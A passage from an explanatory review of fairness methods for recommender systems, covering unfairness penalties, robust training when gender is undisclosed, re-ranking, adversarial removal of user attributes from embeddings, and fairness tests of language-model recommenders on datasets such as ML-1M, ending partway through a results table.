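Yao and Huang add a penalty for unfairness to the prediction error, so that the training program minimises

$$J+\alpha U$$

*J* is the average squared error plus a penalty on extreme values. *U* is one of the unfairness measures, and α sets its weight.

The test used a filtered version of ML-1M with 2,953 users and 1,006 films in action, crime, musical, romance and science fiction. The ratings were split randomly into training and test sets three times. Without a penalty, the rating error was 0.887.

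| What the penalty targeted | Its score without the penalty | Its score with the penalty | Rating error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value unfairness | 0.234 | 0.223 | 0.886 |
| Absolute unfairness | 0.126 | 0.124 | 0.887 |
| Underestimation | 0.107 | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Overestimation | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.885 |
| Difference in average predicted rating | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.887 |

The penalties barely reduced accuracy, as Yao and Huang stress, but the first four achieved little. Value unfairness fell by only 5%, and no penalty can remove the part of it that comes from chance. The difference in average ratings was easier to shrink because it is a single number for the whole dataset rather than an average of about a thousand differences, one for each film.

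A penalty on one measure can also make another worse. Penalising underestimation raised the difference in average predicted ratings from 0.036 to 0.058.

The gains were much larger on the most skewed version of Yao and Huang's simulated course ratings, where the penalty on value unfairness cut it from 0.649 to 0.245 and reduced the error from 0.317 to 0.130. Penalties may therefore work best when unfairness comes from a strong, regular distortion in the data. Yao and Huang report only one strength for each penalty, so their results don't show how quickly accuracy would fall if α were higher.

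A strong enough penalty can reward the program for harming men. Suppose the penalty is the difference between women's average squared error, $E_W$, and men's, $E_M$, and women's is higher. Men supplied 75.4% of the ratings in ML-1M, so the program minimises

$$0.246\,E_W+0.754\,E_M+\alpha\,(E_W-E_M)$$

Reducing women's error always lowers this total. But if α is above 0.754, men's share of the ratings, raising men's error lowers it too. Once the program can't reduce women's error any further, it will make men's predictions worse until the two errors are equal. Keeping α below men's share prevents this.

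Another option is to minimise the error of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\;\max(E_W,E_M)$$

Here θ stands for all the model's parameters. As long as women's error is higher, changes in men's error don't affect the objective. Training might therefore make recommendations much worse for men to make them slightly better for women. Adding some weight on the overall average error would limit such trades. With 21 occupations, errors for the 17 farmers could also determine how the whole model is trained.

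Which group is "worst off" also depends on how the company measures it. In Boratto and colleagues' 2022 comparison, older ML-1M users got lower NDCG than younger ones from every untreated recommender, but their ratings were easier to predict. Minimising the worst group's rating error would therefore focus on younger users, who already had better recommendation lists.

### Training when few users disclose their gender

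Penalties require the group of each user in the training data, and many users don't disclose it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Recommendations with Limited Sensitive Attributes*, compared three ways to cope. A company can apply the penalty only to users who gave their gender. It can train a classifier on those users, guess everyone else's gender and treat the guesses as facts. Or it can guess but allow for mistakes, using distributionally robust training:

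1. Train the classifier and guess the missing genders.
2. Estimate the error rate ρ by testing the classifier on some users whose gender is known.
3. Consider every way of reweighting the ratings in a guessed group that shifts at most a share ρ of the weight.
4. Find the reweighting that makes the model look most unfair, adjust the model to reduce that unfairness, and repeat.

In symbols, with $\hat q$ for the original weights, $\tilde q$ for the new ones and λ for the strength of the penalty, the program solves

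$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\tilde q}\;L(\theta)+\lambda\,U(\theta,\tilde q)\qquad\text{where}\qquad\tfrac12\sum_i|\tilde q_i-\hat q_i|\le\rho$$

*L* is the ordinary training error and *U* is the unfairness. Suppose the average predicted score for users classified as women is 0.60 and the classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Moving a tenth of the weight from films scored 0.3 to films scored 0.9 would raise the average to 0.66. The model has to be acceptably fair at both averages, since either could be the true one.

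Shi and colleagues tested the methods on 4,297 ML-1M users, hiding gender at random for some of them. Unfairness was the difference between the average predicted scores of women and men, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | 10% of genders known | 50% known | 90% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Penalty for known users only | 0.0159 | 0.0058 | 0.0013 |
| Guess and trust the guesses | 0.0095 | 0.0038 | 0.0003 |
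| Distributionally robust training | 0.0034 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| Penalty with every gender known | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

Robust training did best when half or more of the users' genders were missing. With 10% of genders known, it raised the prediction error by about 1%, from 0.4147 to 0.4201. When almost every user's gender was known, treating the guessed genders as correct worked just as well and reduced accuracy less.

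How well guessing works depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately flipped some of the hidden genders. Once more than 20% were wrong, using the guesses was no better than ignoring the users whose gender was hidden. Gender was harder to guess in Tenrec, a dataset of recommendation records from the Chinese company Tencent. With 10% of genders known, guessing the rest left the model slightly less fair than using no penalty (0.0073 against 0.0068).

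For users who refuse to let the company guess their gender, Shi and colleagues assign one at random and set ρ to 1, which allows for any possible error. This respects the refusal, but the model must then satisfy a much stricter condition.

The experiment's conditions were easier than real use in two ways. It kept only users with more than 50 ratings, whose gender is easier to guess, and it hid gender at random. On Last.fm, for example, the people who left the field blank were less active than the rest. An error rate measured on people who disclosed their gender may therefore be too low for those who did not, and the method would then allow for too few mistakes.

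These results also concern parity, not recommendation quality. In the filtered data, 58.7% of the smaller group's ratings were above three stars, compared with 56.6% of the larger group's. This difference of about 0.02 is close to the untreated model's gap of 0.0225, so removing that gap makes the predictions reflect the two groups' ratings less accurately. The same technique could use a gap in errors as *U*, but Shi and colleagues did not test that.

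### Rearranging finished lists

Re-ranking leaves the trained model alone. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) takes the scores that a recommender gave each user's candidate items and chooses new lists under a limit on the gap. Let $s_{ui}$ be the score of item *i* for user *u*, and let $x_{ui}$ be 1 if the item goes on the user's list and 0 if not. The program solves

$$\max\sum_{u,i}s_{ui}x_{ui}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i x_{ui}=k,\quad|Q_1-Q_2|\le\varepsilon$$

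where *k* is the length of a list, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the average quality of the two groups' lists, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The program has to choose all the lists together because the gap depends on all of them. Wang and colleagues consider such methods better suited to user fairness than those that re-rank one list at a time.

The service in the earlier example, with 100 women and 300 men, has three candidate films for each user and shows two. A man's predicted chances of liking his three films are 80%, 60% and 40%, and a woman's are 60%, 40% and 30%. If everyone gets their top two, the average is 70% for men and 50% for women. The company wants a gap of at most 10 percentage points.

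By these estimates, women already get their best two films, so no swap can raise their average. The only way to meet the limit is to give men their third film instead of their second, which lowers men's average to 60% and gives them 60 fewer films they would have liked.

Now suppose recent ratings show women like their third film 60% of the time, not 30%. Swapping it for the second raises women's average to 60%. This meets the same limit and gives women 20 more films they like, without making men's recommendations worse. Re-ranking can help the worse-served group only if it uses information the original scores missed.

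The 2021 paper grouped Amazon customers by how much they bought or spent, not by gender or age. According to *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), the method narrowed the gap between those groups and improved recommendations overall. When Boratto and colleagues applied it to gender on ML-1M, the gap for a matrix factorisation model fell from 0.020 to 0.015 and the overall NDCG stayed at 0.123. By the formulas above, women's score rose slightly, from 0.109 to 0.112, and men's fell from 0.129 to 0.127, so the gap narrowed partly because women got better recommendations.

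In *RecSys-Fairness*, Dos Santos and Comarela (2026) adjust the predicted ratings instead of the lists. They create up to 25 randomly changed copies of all the predictions, and limit the changes for each user to a quarter of that user's average squared error. An optimisation program then picks one copy per user so that the groups' average errors are as close as possible.

They tested this on the 300 most active ML-1M users and the 1,000 most-rated films. With gender as the sensitive attribute and a matrix factorisation model, they report that group unfairness fell by 41% while RMSE rose by 1.3%. Their unfairness measure is based on the square of the gap in average squared error, but the gap itself fell from about 0.112 to 0.086, or 23%.

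Their figures also suggest that the method narrowed the gap without improving predictions for either gender. Of the 300 users, 60 were women. If women supplied a fifth of the ratings and had the higher error, as they did in the 2022 comparison, their average squared error stayed at 0.873 while men's rose from about 0.761 to 0.786. If men had the higher error, predictions got worse for both groups.

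The age results are even weaker. Unfairness fell by 23% on the squared measure, but the seven age groups included only five users under 18 and six over 55. The sample was also limited to the 300 most active users, who are the least likely to need help.

### How often published gains survive

Researchers usually test a new method on data they chose themselves and compare it with doing nothing. To check such results independently, Boratto and colleagues collected 15 methods from leading conferences and journals. They could get only eight to work, even after writing to the inventors for missing code. They tested all eight under the same conditions on ML-1M and the small Last.fm dataset, dividing users into two groups by gender and then by age.

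Counting the cases in their results in which the gap shrank at all gives this picture:

| Gap measured in | ML-1M, gender | ML-1M, age | Last.fm, gender | Last.fm, age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG of the lists | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Error of predicted ratings | 7 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 1 of 13 |

That makes 40 of 92, or 43%. The count is not quite a fair test of three methods that aim at parity, but leaving them out raises the share only to 47%. Many of the reductions were tiny. For gender on ML-1M, most methods that worked on ranked lists cut the gap by 0.003 to 0.008, and men still got significantly better recommendations than women in nearly every case.

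The methods did not usually harm recommendation quality, and overall NDCG on ML-1M mostly changed by 0.006 or less. These results give little support to the common concern that improving fairness greatly reduces accuracy, although a method that changes little can't reduce accuracy much either.

The complete failure for age on Last.fm probably has two causes. With only 268 users, just two of the ten original age gaps were statistically significant, so there may have been little real unfairness to correct. The smaller age group also had the better recommendations in most cases, so a method that gives that group more weight widens the gap. Resampling the data for the popularity model widened the gender gap in the same way. Women already had the better recommendations, and their lead grew from 0.085 to 0.102.

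Before rebalancing anything, a company should find out which group is served worse, rather than assume it is the smaller one. After applying a method, it should check each group's score on users or ratings not used in the correction, and reject any change that narrows the gap without raising the lower score.

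## Removing gender, age and occupation from user representations

Many researchers try to achieve recommendation parity by removing the attribute from the user representation. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the recommender alongside a classifier that predicts the attribute and penalises the recommender when the predictions are accurate.

### Training against a classifier

The version by Bose and Hamilton has three parts. The recommender learns an embedding for each user and film. A filter, a small neural network, turns the user's embedding into a new one of the same length, and the recommender predicts ratings from this filtered embedding. A classifier predicts the user's gender from the same filtered embedding.

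Let $\mathbf r_u$ be the user's embedding and *f* the filter. The recommender and filter train together to minimise

$$L=L_{\text{rec}}\bigl(f(\mathbf r_u)\bigr)-\lambda\,L_C\bigl(f(\mathbf r_u)\bigr)$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation error, $L_C$ is the classifier's error and λ sets how much hiding the attribute counts. The classifier's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If it gives a woman a 90% chance of being a woman, the error is 0.11, and at 50% it is 0.69.

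Suppose one filter gives a recommendation error of 0.40 and a classifier error of 0.25, and another gives 0.50 and 0.55. The totals are 0.40 − 0.25λ and 0.50 − 0.55λ, so training favours the second filter, which hides more, when λ is above 1/3.

Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. Keep the classifier fixed and adjust the recommender and filter to lower *L*.
2. Keep the recommender and filter fixed and adjust the classifier to lower $L_C$. Bose and Hamilton make five of these updates for each one of the first kind, and Li and colleagues make ten.

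Retraining the classifier prevents the filter from defeating it by making women's embeddings look like men's and men's like women's. A classifier that stayed the same would be wrong about every user after this swap, but anyone could recover the users' genders by reversing its predictions.

For the final test, the researchers freeze the embeddings, train a new classifier on some of the users, and test it on the rest. The original classifier would be a poor test because the filter was trained against it. In both studies the new classifier has the same design as the original, so a different kind of classifier might still recover some sensitive information.

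Bose and Hamilton also give a convergence theorem. It concerns mutual information, which measures how much the embedding reduces uncertainty about the attribute and is zero when the two are independent. For an attribute with two values, the theorem says that mutual information approaches zero as λ grows without limit, provided that:

- the filter, recommender and classifier are flexible enough to represent whatever functions they need;
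- the classifier reaches its best possible performance in every round;
- the recommender and filter then improve against that classifier.

Li and colleagues prove a similar result, and both proofs rely on an earlier result about generative adversarial networks. In practice, λ is finite, and five or ten updates may not be enough to make the classifier optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee useful recommendations, because, as Bose and Hamilton acknowledge, a filter that gave every user the same embedding would satisfy it.

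### Gender, age and occupation on ML-1M

Bose and Hamilton trained a separate model against each attribute and another against all three together. They scored the fresh classifier by AUC for gender and by micro-averaged F1 for age and occupation. Micro-averaged F1 here is the share of users the classifier places in the right category.

| Attribute | No removal | Trained against this attribute alone | Trained against all three | Always guessing the largest group |
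|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (AUC) | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.5 |
| Age (share correct) | 0.412 | 0.333 | 0.313 | 0.367 |
| Occupation (share correct) | 0.146 | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.126 |

The gender result looks excellent. For age, the classifier started only 4.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the largest group and ended 5.4 points below it. A good classifier should do at least as well as that constant guess on average, so the low score suggests that the classifier was badly trained and isn't evidence that the embeddings contained no information about age. Accuracy can also miss leakage about small groups, such as the oldest users.

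The occupation scores are even less informative. The classifier was tested on only about 600 users, so chance alone could explain its original two-point lead over always guessing the same occupation. By this score, there was hardly any leakage to remove.

Hiding all three attributes raised the typical rating error from 0.865 to 1.01 stars. Bose and Hamilton describe the increase as roughly 10%, but these figures give about 17%. Predicting each film's average rating for every user gives an error of about 0.98 on the public ratings, so the filtered model seems to have done slightly worse than a method that uses no information about the user.

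This makes the near-perfect gender score less impressive, because an embedding that contains little information about a person will also contain little about their gender. Adversarial training also greatly reduced the differences between groups in the average predicted rating of each film, but predictions that hardly vary between users would have the same effect.

### Letting each user choose

Some users may want the system to ignore their gender but use their age. Bose and Hamilton train one filter per attribute and average the outputs of the filters the user chooses. During training, they select each attribute at random with probability one half, so that the filters learn to work in different combinations.

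If the gender filter removes only gender and the age filter removes only age, each output still contains the attribute the other removed, so their average contains both. Training therefore pushes each filter to remove both attributes, which is a drawback of averaging because some users will want only one hidden.

Li and colleagues compared this combined method with training a separate filter for every possible choice. Three attributes need seven separate filters, which is manageable, but ten would need 1,023. They tested both methods on four recommenders, using ML-1M's seven age groups and 21 occupations. The table gives the fresh classifier's AUC, with the score for age and occupation averaged over all pairs of groups:

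| Recommender | Filters | Gender | Age | Occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMF (matrix factorisation) | none | 0.770 | 0.843 | 0.602 |
| | separate | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.529 |
| | combined | 0.553 | 0.595 | 0.540 |
| BiasedMF (matrix factorisation with rating averages) | none | 0.787 | 0.840 | 0.606 |
| | separate | 0.535 | 0.560 | 0.526 |
| | combined | 0.552 | 0.576 | 0.530 |
| DeepModel (neural network) | none | 0.717 | 0.757 | 0.548 |
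| | separate | 0.555 | 0.583 | 0.545 |
| | combined | 0.537 | 0.608 | 0.525 |
| DMF (neural matrix factorisation) | none | 0.705 | 0.724 | 0.571 |
| | separate | 0.607 | 0.567 | 0.529 |
| | combined | 0.500 | 0.530 | 0.512 |

These results are stronger evidence than Bose and Hamilton's age and occupation scores, because guessing the largest group doesn't raise AUC. Most of the leakage disappeared. Li and colleagues describe the remaining scores as around 0.5, but a few are higher, such as 0.607 for gender in DMF. The separate filters barely reduced the leakage of occupation in DeepModel.

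The ranking cost was moderate. These are the NDCG scores for BiasedMF, with lists of five films:

| Attributes hidden | Separate filters | Combined filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| Gender | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Age | 0.474 | 0.467 |
| Occupation | 0.475 | 0.467 |
| Gender and age | 0.471 | 0.473 |
| Gender and occupation | 0.470 | 0.474 |
| Age and occupation | 0.467 | 0.474 |

Hiding all three attributes with a separate filter lowered the score by 8%, to 0.457. The scores are much higher than the roughly 0.14 reported elsewhere for ML-1M because the recommender only had to rank each held-out film against 100 random films that the user hadn't rated.

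With combined filters, users who hid only gender got worse recommendations than users who hid both gender and age. Li and colleagues explain that each combined filter also removes information it should have kept. Averaging two filters' outputs may recover some of that information, since the filters won't remove exactly the same things. Li and colleagues recommend separate filters when there are only a few attributes.

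A site with many attributes also needs the filters to work in combinations that were not used in training. Bose and Hamilton tested this on Reddit, where the ten attributes were whether a user had commented in particular communities. They left out a tenth of the combinations during training, and the AUC for these was only 0.025 worse. Vassøy and Langseth describe a later design in which a prompt attached to the model's input selects the attributes to hide.

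### New users and larger embeddings

In both studies, the fresh classifier was tested on users it hadn't seen, but the recommender had already learned an embedding for each of them. The low scores therefore apply to existing users. In Vassøy and colleagues' 2026 tests on new users, scores never fell much below 0.6. They attribute perfect scores in other studies to testing on existing users or to overfitted classifiers.

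Vassøy, Langseth and Kille (2023), in *Providing Previously Unseen Users Fair Recommendations Using Variational Autoencoders*, measured how much hiding new users' gender and age worsens recommendations on ML-1M. Their recommender compresses a person's list of liked films into a short representation, so it can recommend films to someone who wasn't in the training data.

| Model | NDCG | Gender AUC | Age AUC |
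|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.321 | 0.804 | 0.859 |
| Adversarial training | 0.280 | 0.678 | 0.675 |
| Split representation | 0.286 | 0.652 | 0.629 |
| Split representation with added noise | 0.256 | 0.595 | 0.562 |

Adversarial training reduced NDCG by 13% and left clear traces of gender and age in the representation. The split model, which worked slightly better, divides the representation into two parts. The first learns to predict gender and age, a penalty discourages the second from correlating with the first, and the recommender uses only the second. Adding random noise to the representation hid more of this information but brought the total loss in NDCG to 20%. A site could let users turn the noise on themselves, since it requires no retraining.

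(The paper gives the age boundary as 35, but its count of about 1,400 older users matches the number aged 45 or over, perhaps because the dataset stores the 35–44 bracket as "35".)

New users may be the people who most need the system to ignore their gender. Vassøy, Langseth and Kille give the example of a man who likes romance films and hopes to become a florist. If the system first shows him action films and jobs in physical labour, he may not come back.

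Adversarial training can also fail for existing users. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues applied it to ML-1M without a separate filter. They reversed the classifier's training signal to the user embeddings, so each update improved the classifier while making the embeddings harder to classify.

With ten numbers per user and λ set to 1, several kinds of classifier guessed gender and age no better than always picking the largest group. With 50 numbers per user and the same λ, a fresh classifier guessed gender correctly for 86% of users, compared with 78% without adversarial training, and age for 70%, compared with 45%. When λ was 0.1, leakage from the 50-number embeddings almost disappeared by the same measure.

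The treatment had made the embeddings reveal far more about users than before. The classifier used in training had probably failed to keep up with the changing embeddings, which breaks the theorem's second condition. Anyone who changes the embedding size or λ needs to repeat the leakage test.

### Changing the history or the model's expectations

Another approach is to change the history that goes into the recommender. In VAErel, a method from Vassøy and colleagues, a classifier that predicts gender from the representation also indicates which films to add or remove to make the prediction less certain. If a woman's history includes *Clueless*, for example, the program might delete it and add *Heat*. It repeats this until it reaches a maximum number of changes. Users can then see how the program altered their history and how that affected their recommendations, which is much harder to show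 when a filter changes unlabeled numbers.

*Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024) chooses whose histories to alter, and which items to change, by measuring how stereotypical the users and items are. This limits the number of users affected, which makes sense because a woman whose tastes aren't stereotypical may already be hard to classify. *Towards user oriented privacy for recommender system data* reports that a recommender trained on altered histories performed about as well as one trained on the originals, while a classifier could no longer reliably predict gender from the altered histories. Altering the histories also affected the fairness and diversity of the recommendations, so the quality gap still needs to be measured when gender is hidden.

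*Mitigating Latent User Biases in Pre-trained VAE Recommendation Models* transforms the input to an already trained model, so a site can switch protection of sensitive attributes on or off without training a second model.

Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, avoid the contest with a classifier altogether. Their model predicts who has rated what by combining embeddings with a prior, meaning what the model expects before it looks at the embeddings. Suppose 90 of the 1,709 women in ML-1M and 110 of the 4,331 men have rated *Clueless*. Leaving aside how active each user is, the method works like this:

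1. During training, the prior includes gender. It expects 5.3% of women and 2.5% of men to have rated the film.
2. The embeddings learn only what the prior doesn't explain, such as which women and which men rated it. They have little reason to store gender.
3. When the system makes recommendations, a neutral prior replaces the first one and expects 3.3% of all users to have rated the film.

On ML-100K, two kinds of classifier did no better than chance at recovering gender, age or occupation from the embeddings, and the model's predictions lost little accuracy. Bose and Hamilton's method also hid the attributes, but its predictions lost much more accuracy. The comparison is encouraging for informative priors, but ML-100K has only 943 users. The classifiers were tested on a fifth of them, which is about 190 users for 21 occupations, and all of these users were already in the network on which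 the embeddings were trained.

The method also depends on the prior capturing the whole pattern. In a co-author network of computer scientists, a more flexible classifier could still predict the continent where they worked. The prior also needs a separate constraint for each category, so using it for exact ages would be impractical. *Simultaneous unlearning of multiple protected user attributes* extends adversarial training to continuous values, which would let a company hide age in years without first grouping ages into bins.

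### Penalties compared with adversarial training

Researchers typically use penalties to even out results between groups and adversarial training to hide attributes. *Investigating User-Side Fairness in Outcome and Process for Multi-Type Sensitive Attributes* (*ACM Transactions on Recommender Systems*, 2025) compares the two approaches on both equal results across groups ("outcome fairness") and independence from the attribute ("process fairness").

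The experiments used four datasets and three kinds of user attribute: behavioural (such as activity level), demographic (such as gender and age) and psychological (such as personality and curiosity). The form of unfairness varied with the kind of attribute. The paper concludes that adversarial training has more potential than penalties (also called regularisation) to balance the two aims.

That is a reason to try adversarial training when a company cares about both aims, but the choice should depend on the attribute. For example, hiding how active someone is doesn't give the recommender more ratings to learn from, so light users could still get poor lists. A company can also combine the approaches. Vassøy and Langseth describe a model that uses both an adversarial classifier and a penalty for representing one group's histories less accurately than the average user's.

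### Tastes that removal erases

Zhu and colleagues object that blocking all of an attribute's influence also removes legitimate tastes. The objection applies directly to adversarial training, because an embedding that is independent of gender can't fully represent tastes that differ between women and men.

Resheff and colleagues prove that very accurate predictions must reveal the attribute. Let *v* be whether a user wants a film, $\hat v$ the prediction and *d* the user's gender. Then

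$$I(v;\hat v)>H(v\mid d)\quad\Rightarrow\quad I(\hat v;d)>0$$

The first term is the amount of information the prediction contains about what the user wants, and the second is the uncertainty about what the user wants that remains once we know their gender. If the first is larger, the prediction must contain some information about gender.

They conclude that every meaningful recommender leaks, but their theorem covers only very accurate predictions. On the service with 100 women and 300 men, where 80% of the women and 20% of the men want *Emma*, the uncertainty about who wants it is 0.93 bits, and it falls to 0.72 once gender is known. Even for a film whose appeal differs this much by gender, the theorem applies only to predictions that remove more than 0.72 of the 0.93 bits, or over three-quarters of the uncertainty. Real recommenders are usually far less accurate, so some leakage may be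 avoidable, though avoiding it may have drawbacks.

Zhu and colleagues measured that downside in job recommendations, with age, gender and education as the sensitive attributes. They counted adverts that people had dismissed as unfair. To protect privacy, they used artificial records produced by a model trained on LinkedIn data.

| Use of the attributes | NDCG | Rate of unfair adverts in the top ten |
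|---|---|---|
| Left out of the input | 0.255 | 0.070 |
| Used freely | 0.304 | 0.072 |
| All influence removed by adversarial training | 0.237 | 0.059 |
| Only the supposedly unfair influence removed | 0.299 | 0.065 |

Selective removal gave much better recommendations than complete removal, but it also recommended more of the adverts that counted as unfair. Much of its advantage comes from using age, gender and education as inputs, which raises NDCG from 0.255 to 0.304 even when nothing is removed. The results support the objection only weakly, because dismissals are a poor sign of unfairness.

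One argument for letting users choose is that nobody then has to decide for everyone which tastes are legitimate. A woman who gets more romances can leave the filter off if she enjoys this or turn it on if she resents it. *Adaptive Fair Representation Learning for Personalized Fairness in Recommendations via Information Alignment* takes this further, as Vassøy and colleagues describe it, with a model that separates a neutral representation from the parts specific to each attribute, then adds back the parts the user allows.

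People seem to like such controls. Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff (2025), in *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, let Dutch participants adjust sliders for genre variety and for artists' popularity, gender and nationality. Over 42 sessions, the sliders made the recommendations seem fairer and gave participants a greater sense of control. But the gender slider applied to the artists, so the study doesn't show how many listeners would hide their own gender.

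Bose and Hamilton warn that letting users choose whether to hide their gender could create a new inequality, because women may ask for protection more often than men. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men hide their gender, and doing so lowers a person's NDCG by 3.7%, as it did for BiasedMF with a separate filter. If the two groups' scores were equal to begin with, women's average would fall by 2.2% and men's by 0.7%.

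The request would also give a clue to the user's gender. With those rates and the numbers of women and men in ML-1M, 54% of the people who hid their gender would be women, compared with 28% of all users. A company that offers the choice should therefore keep the setting out of the recommender's training data and away from advertisers. Turning the protection on for everyone would remove this clue, but then people who never objected to the use of their gender would get worse recommendations too.

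## User attributes in recommenders built on language models

The methods in the previous section remove gender or age from the numbers a recommender has learned for each user. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can recommend films without such numbers. The company puts the user's history into a written request (the prompt), asks for ten films the user would like, and gets titles back as text.

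The model produces this text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, based on the prompt and the text so far, and either takes the most probable one or draws one at random. Suppose that for some history *Heat* has a 31% chance of coming first and *Emma* 30%. A slight change in the prompt can reverse that order, and the new first title then influences the second. This sensitivity to wording complicates fairness tests.

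### How an attribute gets into a recommendation

A user may state an attribute in the prompt ("I'm a retired teacher, what should I watch?"), or the company may add it from the user's account. The model may also infer it from a name, a pronoun or the user's history. The attribute matters because the model's training text links groups of people with tastes, for example women with romances. These stereotypes can also affect recommendations when the prompt contains no clue about the user, if the titles the model recommends by default suit some groups better than others.

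### Two lists for the same history

The standard test sends the model a neutral prompt, then the same prompt with one attribute added, and compares the two lists. Here is an invented example with five films:

| Place | Neutral prompt | Same prompt plus "The user is a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Heat* | *Emma* |
| 2 | *Alien* | *Clueless* |
| 3 | *Fargo* | *Heat* |
| 4 | *Clueless* | *Titanic* |
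| 5 | *Emma* | *Notting Hill* |

The simplest overlap score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of films on both lists by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 1. Here, three films are on both lists and seven are on at least one, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $A_d$ be the share of films that the two lists have in common in their first *d* places. For lists with *K* places,

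$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\left(A_1+pA_2+\dots+p^{K-1}A_K\right)+p^K A_K$$

With *p* = 0.9, the usual setting, the example scores 0.46. Researchers often report 1 minus this score, here 0.54, as the amount of change.

Neither score shows whether the woman got a worse list. When the prompt names her gender, NDCG rises from 0.85 to 0.92 if she wanted *Heat* and *Emma*, but falls from 0.69 to 0 if she wanted *Alien* and *Fargo*. The overlap is the same in both cases, so a tester also needs to measure the quality of the recommendations.

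### The first benchmarks

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, introduced this test as a benchmark called FaiRLLM. Their prompts contained no viewing history, just a statement such as "I am a fan of" followed by one of 500 singers or 500 directors, with or without an attribute. ChatGPT then had to name 20 songs or films. For each value of an attribute (such as "female"), they averaged the Jaccard similarity to the neutral lists:

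| Attribute | Films, least and most similar group | Music, least and most similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.459 and 0.545 | 0.762 and 0.780 |
| Age | 0.512 and 0.541 | 0.774 and 0.788 |
| Occupation | 0.459 and 0.512 | 0.756 and 0.797 |
| Race | 0.325 and 0.491 | 0.737 and 0.754 |

In the film test, naming the user's gender replaced roughly six or seven of the 20 titles. That is a large change, but gender was one of only two facts the model had about the user.

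FaiRLLM measures unfairness as the gap between the two similarities in each cell, for example 0.087 for gender and films. The reasoning is that a model treats men as the default if its neutral list is closer to men's lists than to women's. But if naming either gender replaced every film in the neutral list, both similarities would be 0 and the model would look perfectly fair by this measure.

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, object that a changed list may just be better personalised. They tested GPT-3.5 and a small version of GPT-4 on 150 users each from ML-1M and Last.fm, with ten items from each user's history in the prompt. When the prompt used the user's top-rated films, the lists produced by naming a gender had a similarity to the neutral lists of 0.61 for one gender and 0.68 for the other. With ten films picked at random, the similarity was only 0.17. That drop may have nothing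 to do with gender, because the program may have drawn a new random sample for each prompt, in which case the two prompts described different histories.

Their alternative measure compares only the films in the two lists that the user really liked. They say this makes unfairness 3 to 10 times lower, but their example figures show reductions by factors of 4.2 for gender, 2.1 for age and 1.6 for the two combined. Even these are hard to interpret, because the similarity scores fell close to zero, which left little room for groups to differ. Comparing the NDCG of the two lists would be simpler.

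All these models are long out of date, so the two benchmarks now matter mainly for the methods they introduced.

### Rewording the prompt changes the list too

What both benchmarks lacked was a measure of how much the list changes when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, supplied one. They tested two commercial models on offer in September 2026 and one small open model, with up to 600 users from each of two datasets and 25 items of history per prompt. One version of the prompt added a sentence with the user's recorded gender, age group or both. Three other versions reworded the request without adding anything about the user. The table shows the average change from the neutral list, as 1 minus rank-biased overlap:

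| Dataset | Model | Request reworded | Attribute added | Shift towards the group's favourites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-1M | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.060 |
| ML-1M | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.055 |
| ML-1M | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.058 |
| Last.fm | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.068 |
| Last.fm | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Last.fm | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.065 |

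Rewording alone changed the recommendation lists 87% to 96% as much as naming the attribute did. Without that comparison, a tester would have attributed nearly all of the change to gender and age.

The last column is better evidence of a real effect, because it measures direction. Gan and Dong score each film by its popularity in the user's group minus its popularity among all users, where 1 is the popularity of the most popular film. A film at 0.55 among women and 0.45 overall scores 0.10. Naming the attribute raised the list's average score by about 0.06 in every test, so the lists moved towards what the group tends to like. They report this score only for prompts that named an attribute. Random rewording should not move the score in a consistent direction, but this was worth checking. A stricter control would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since adding a sentence may have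 a different effect from rewording one.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested six open models by swapping one word, such as "woman" for "man", and comparing the two lists of ten recommendations. On MovieLens, the average change was 0.45 for gender, 0.63 for age and 0.71 for race. They call this sensitivity pervasive, but they did not measure how much harmless rewording changes the lists. Gan and Dong measured that effect on ML-1M and found changes of 0.45 to 0.50. The comparison is rough because the models and list lengths differed, but the gender result may be mostly instability under any rewording. The race result is harder to explain that way, especially for Mistral-7B, where it reached 0.98.

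Neither of these 2026 studies tested occupation.

### Why one study found little change

Rampisela and colleagues came to a calmer conclusion about their four open models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. They judged the results with and without three attributes in the prompt "generally comparable", apart from Ministral-8B on music. The attributes were gender, age and occupation for films, and gender, age and country for music. For jobs they were degree, years of experience and field of study. These are the average NDCG scores without and with the attributes:

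| Model | Films (620 users) | Jobs (523 users) | Music (16,611 users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 → 0.215 | 0.041 → 0.025 | 0.462 → 0.463 |
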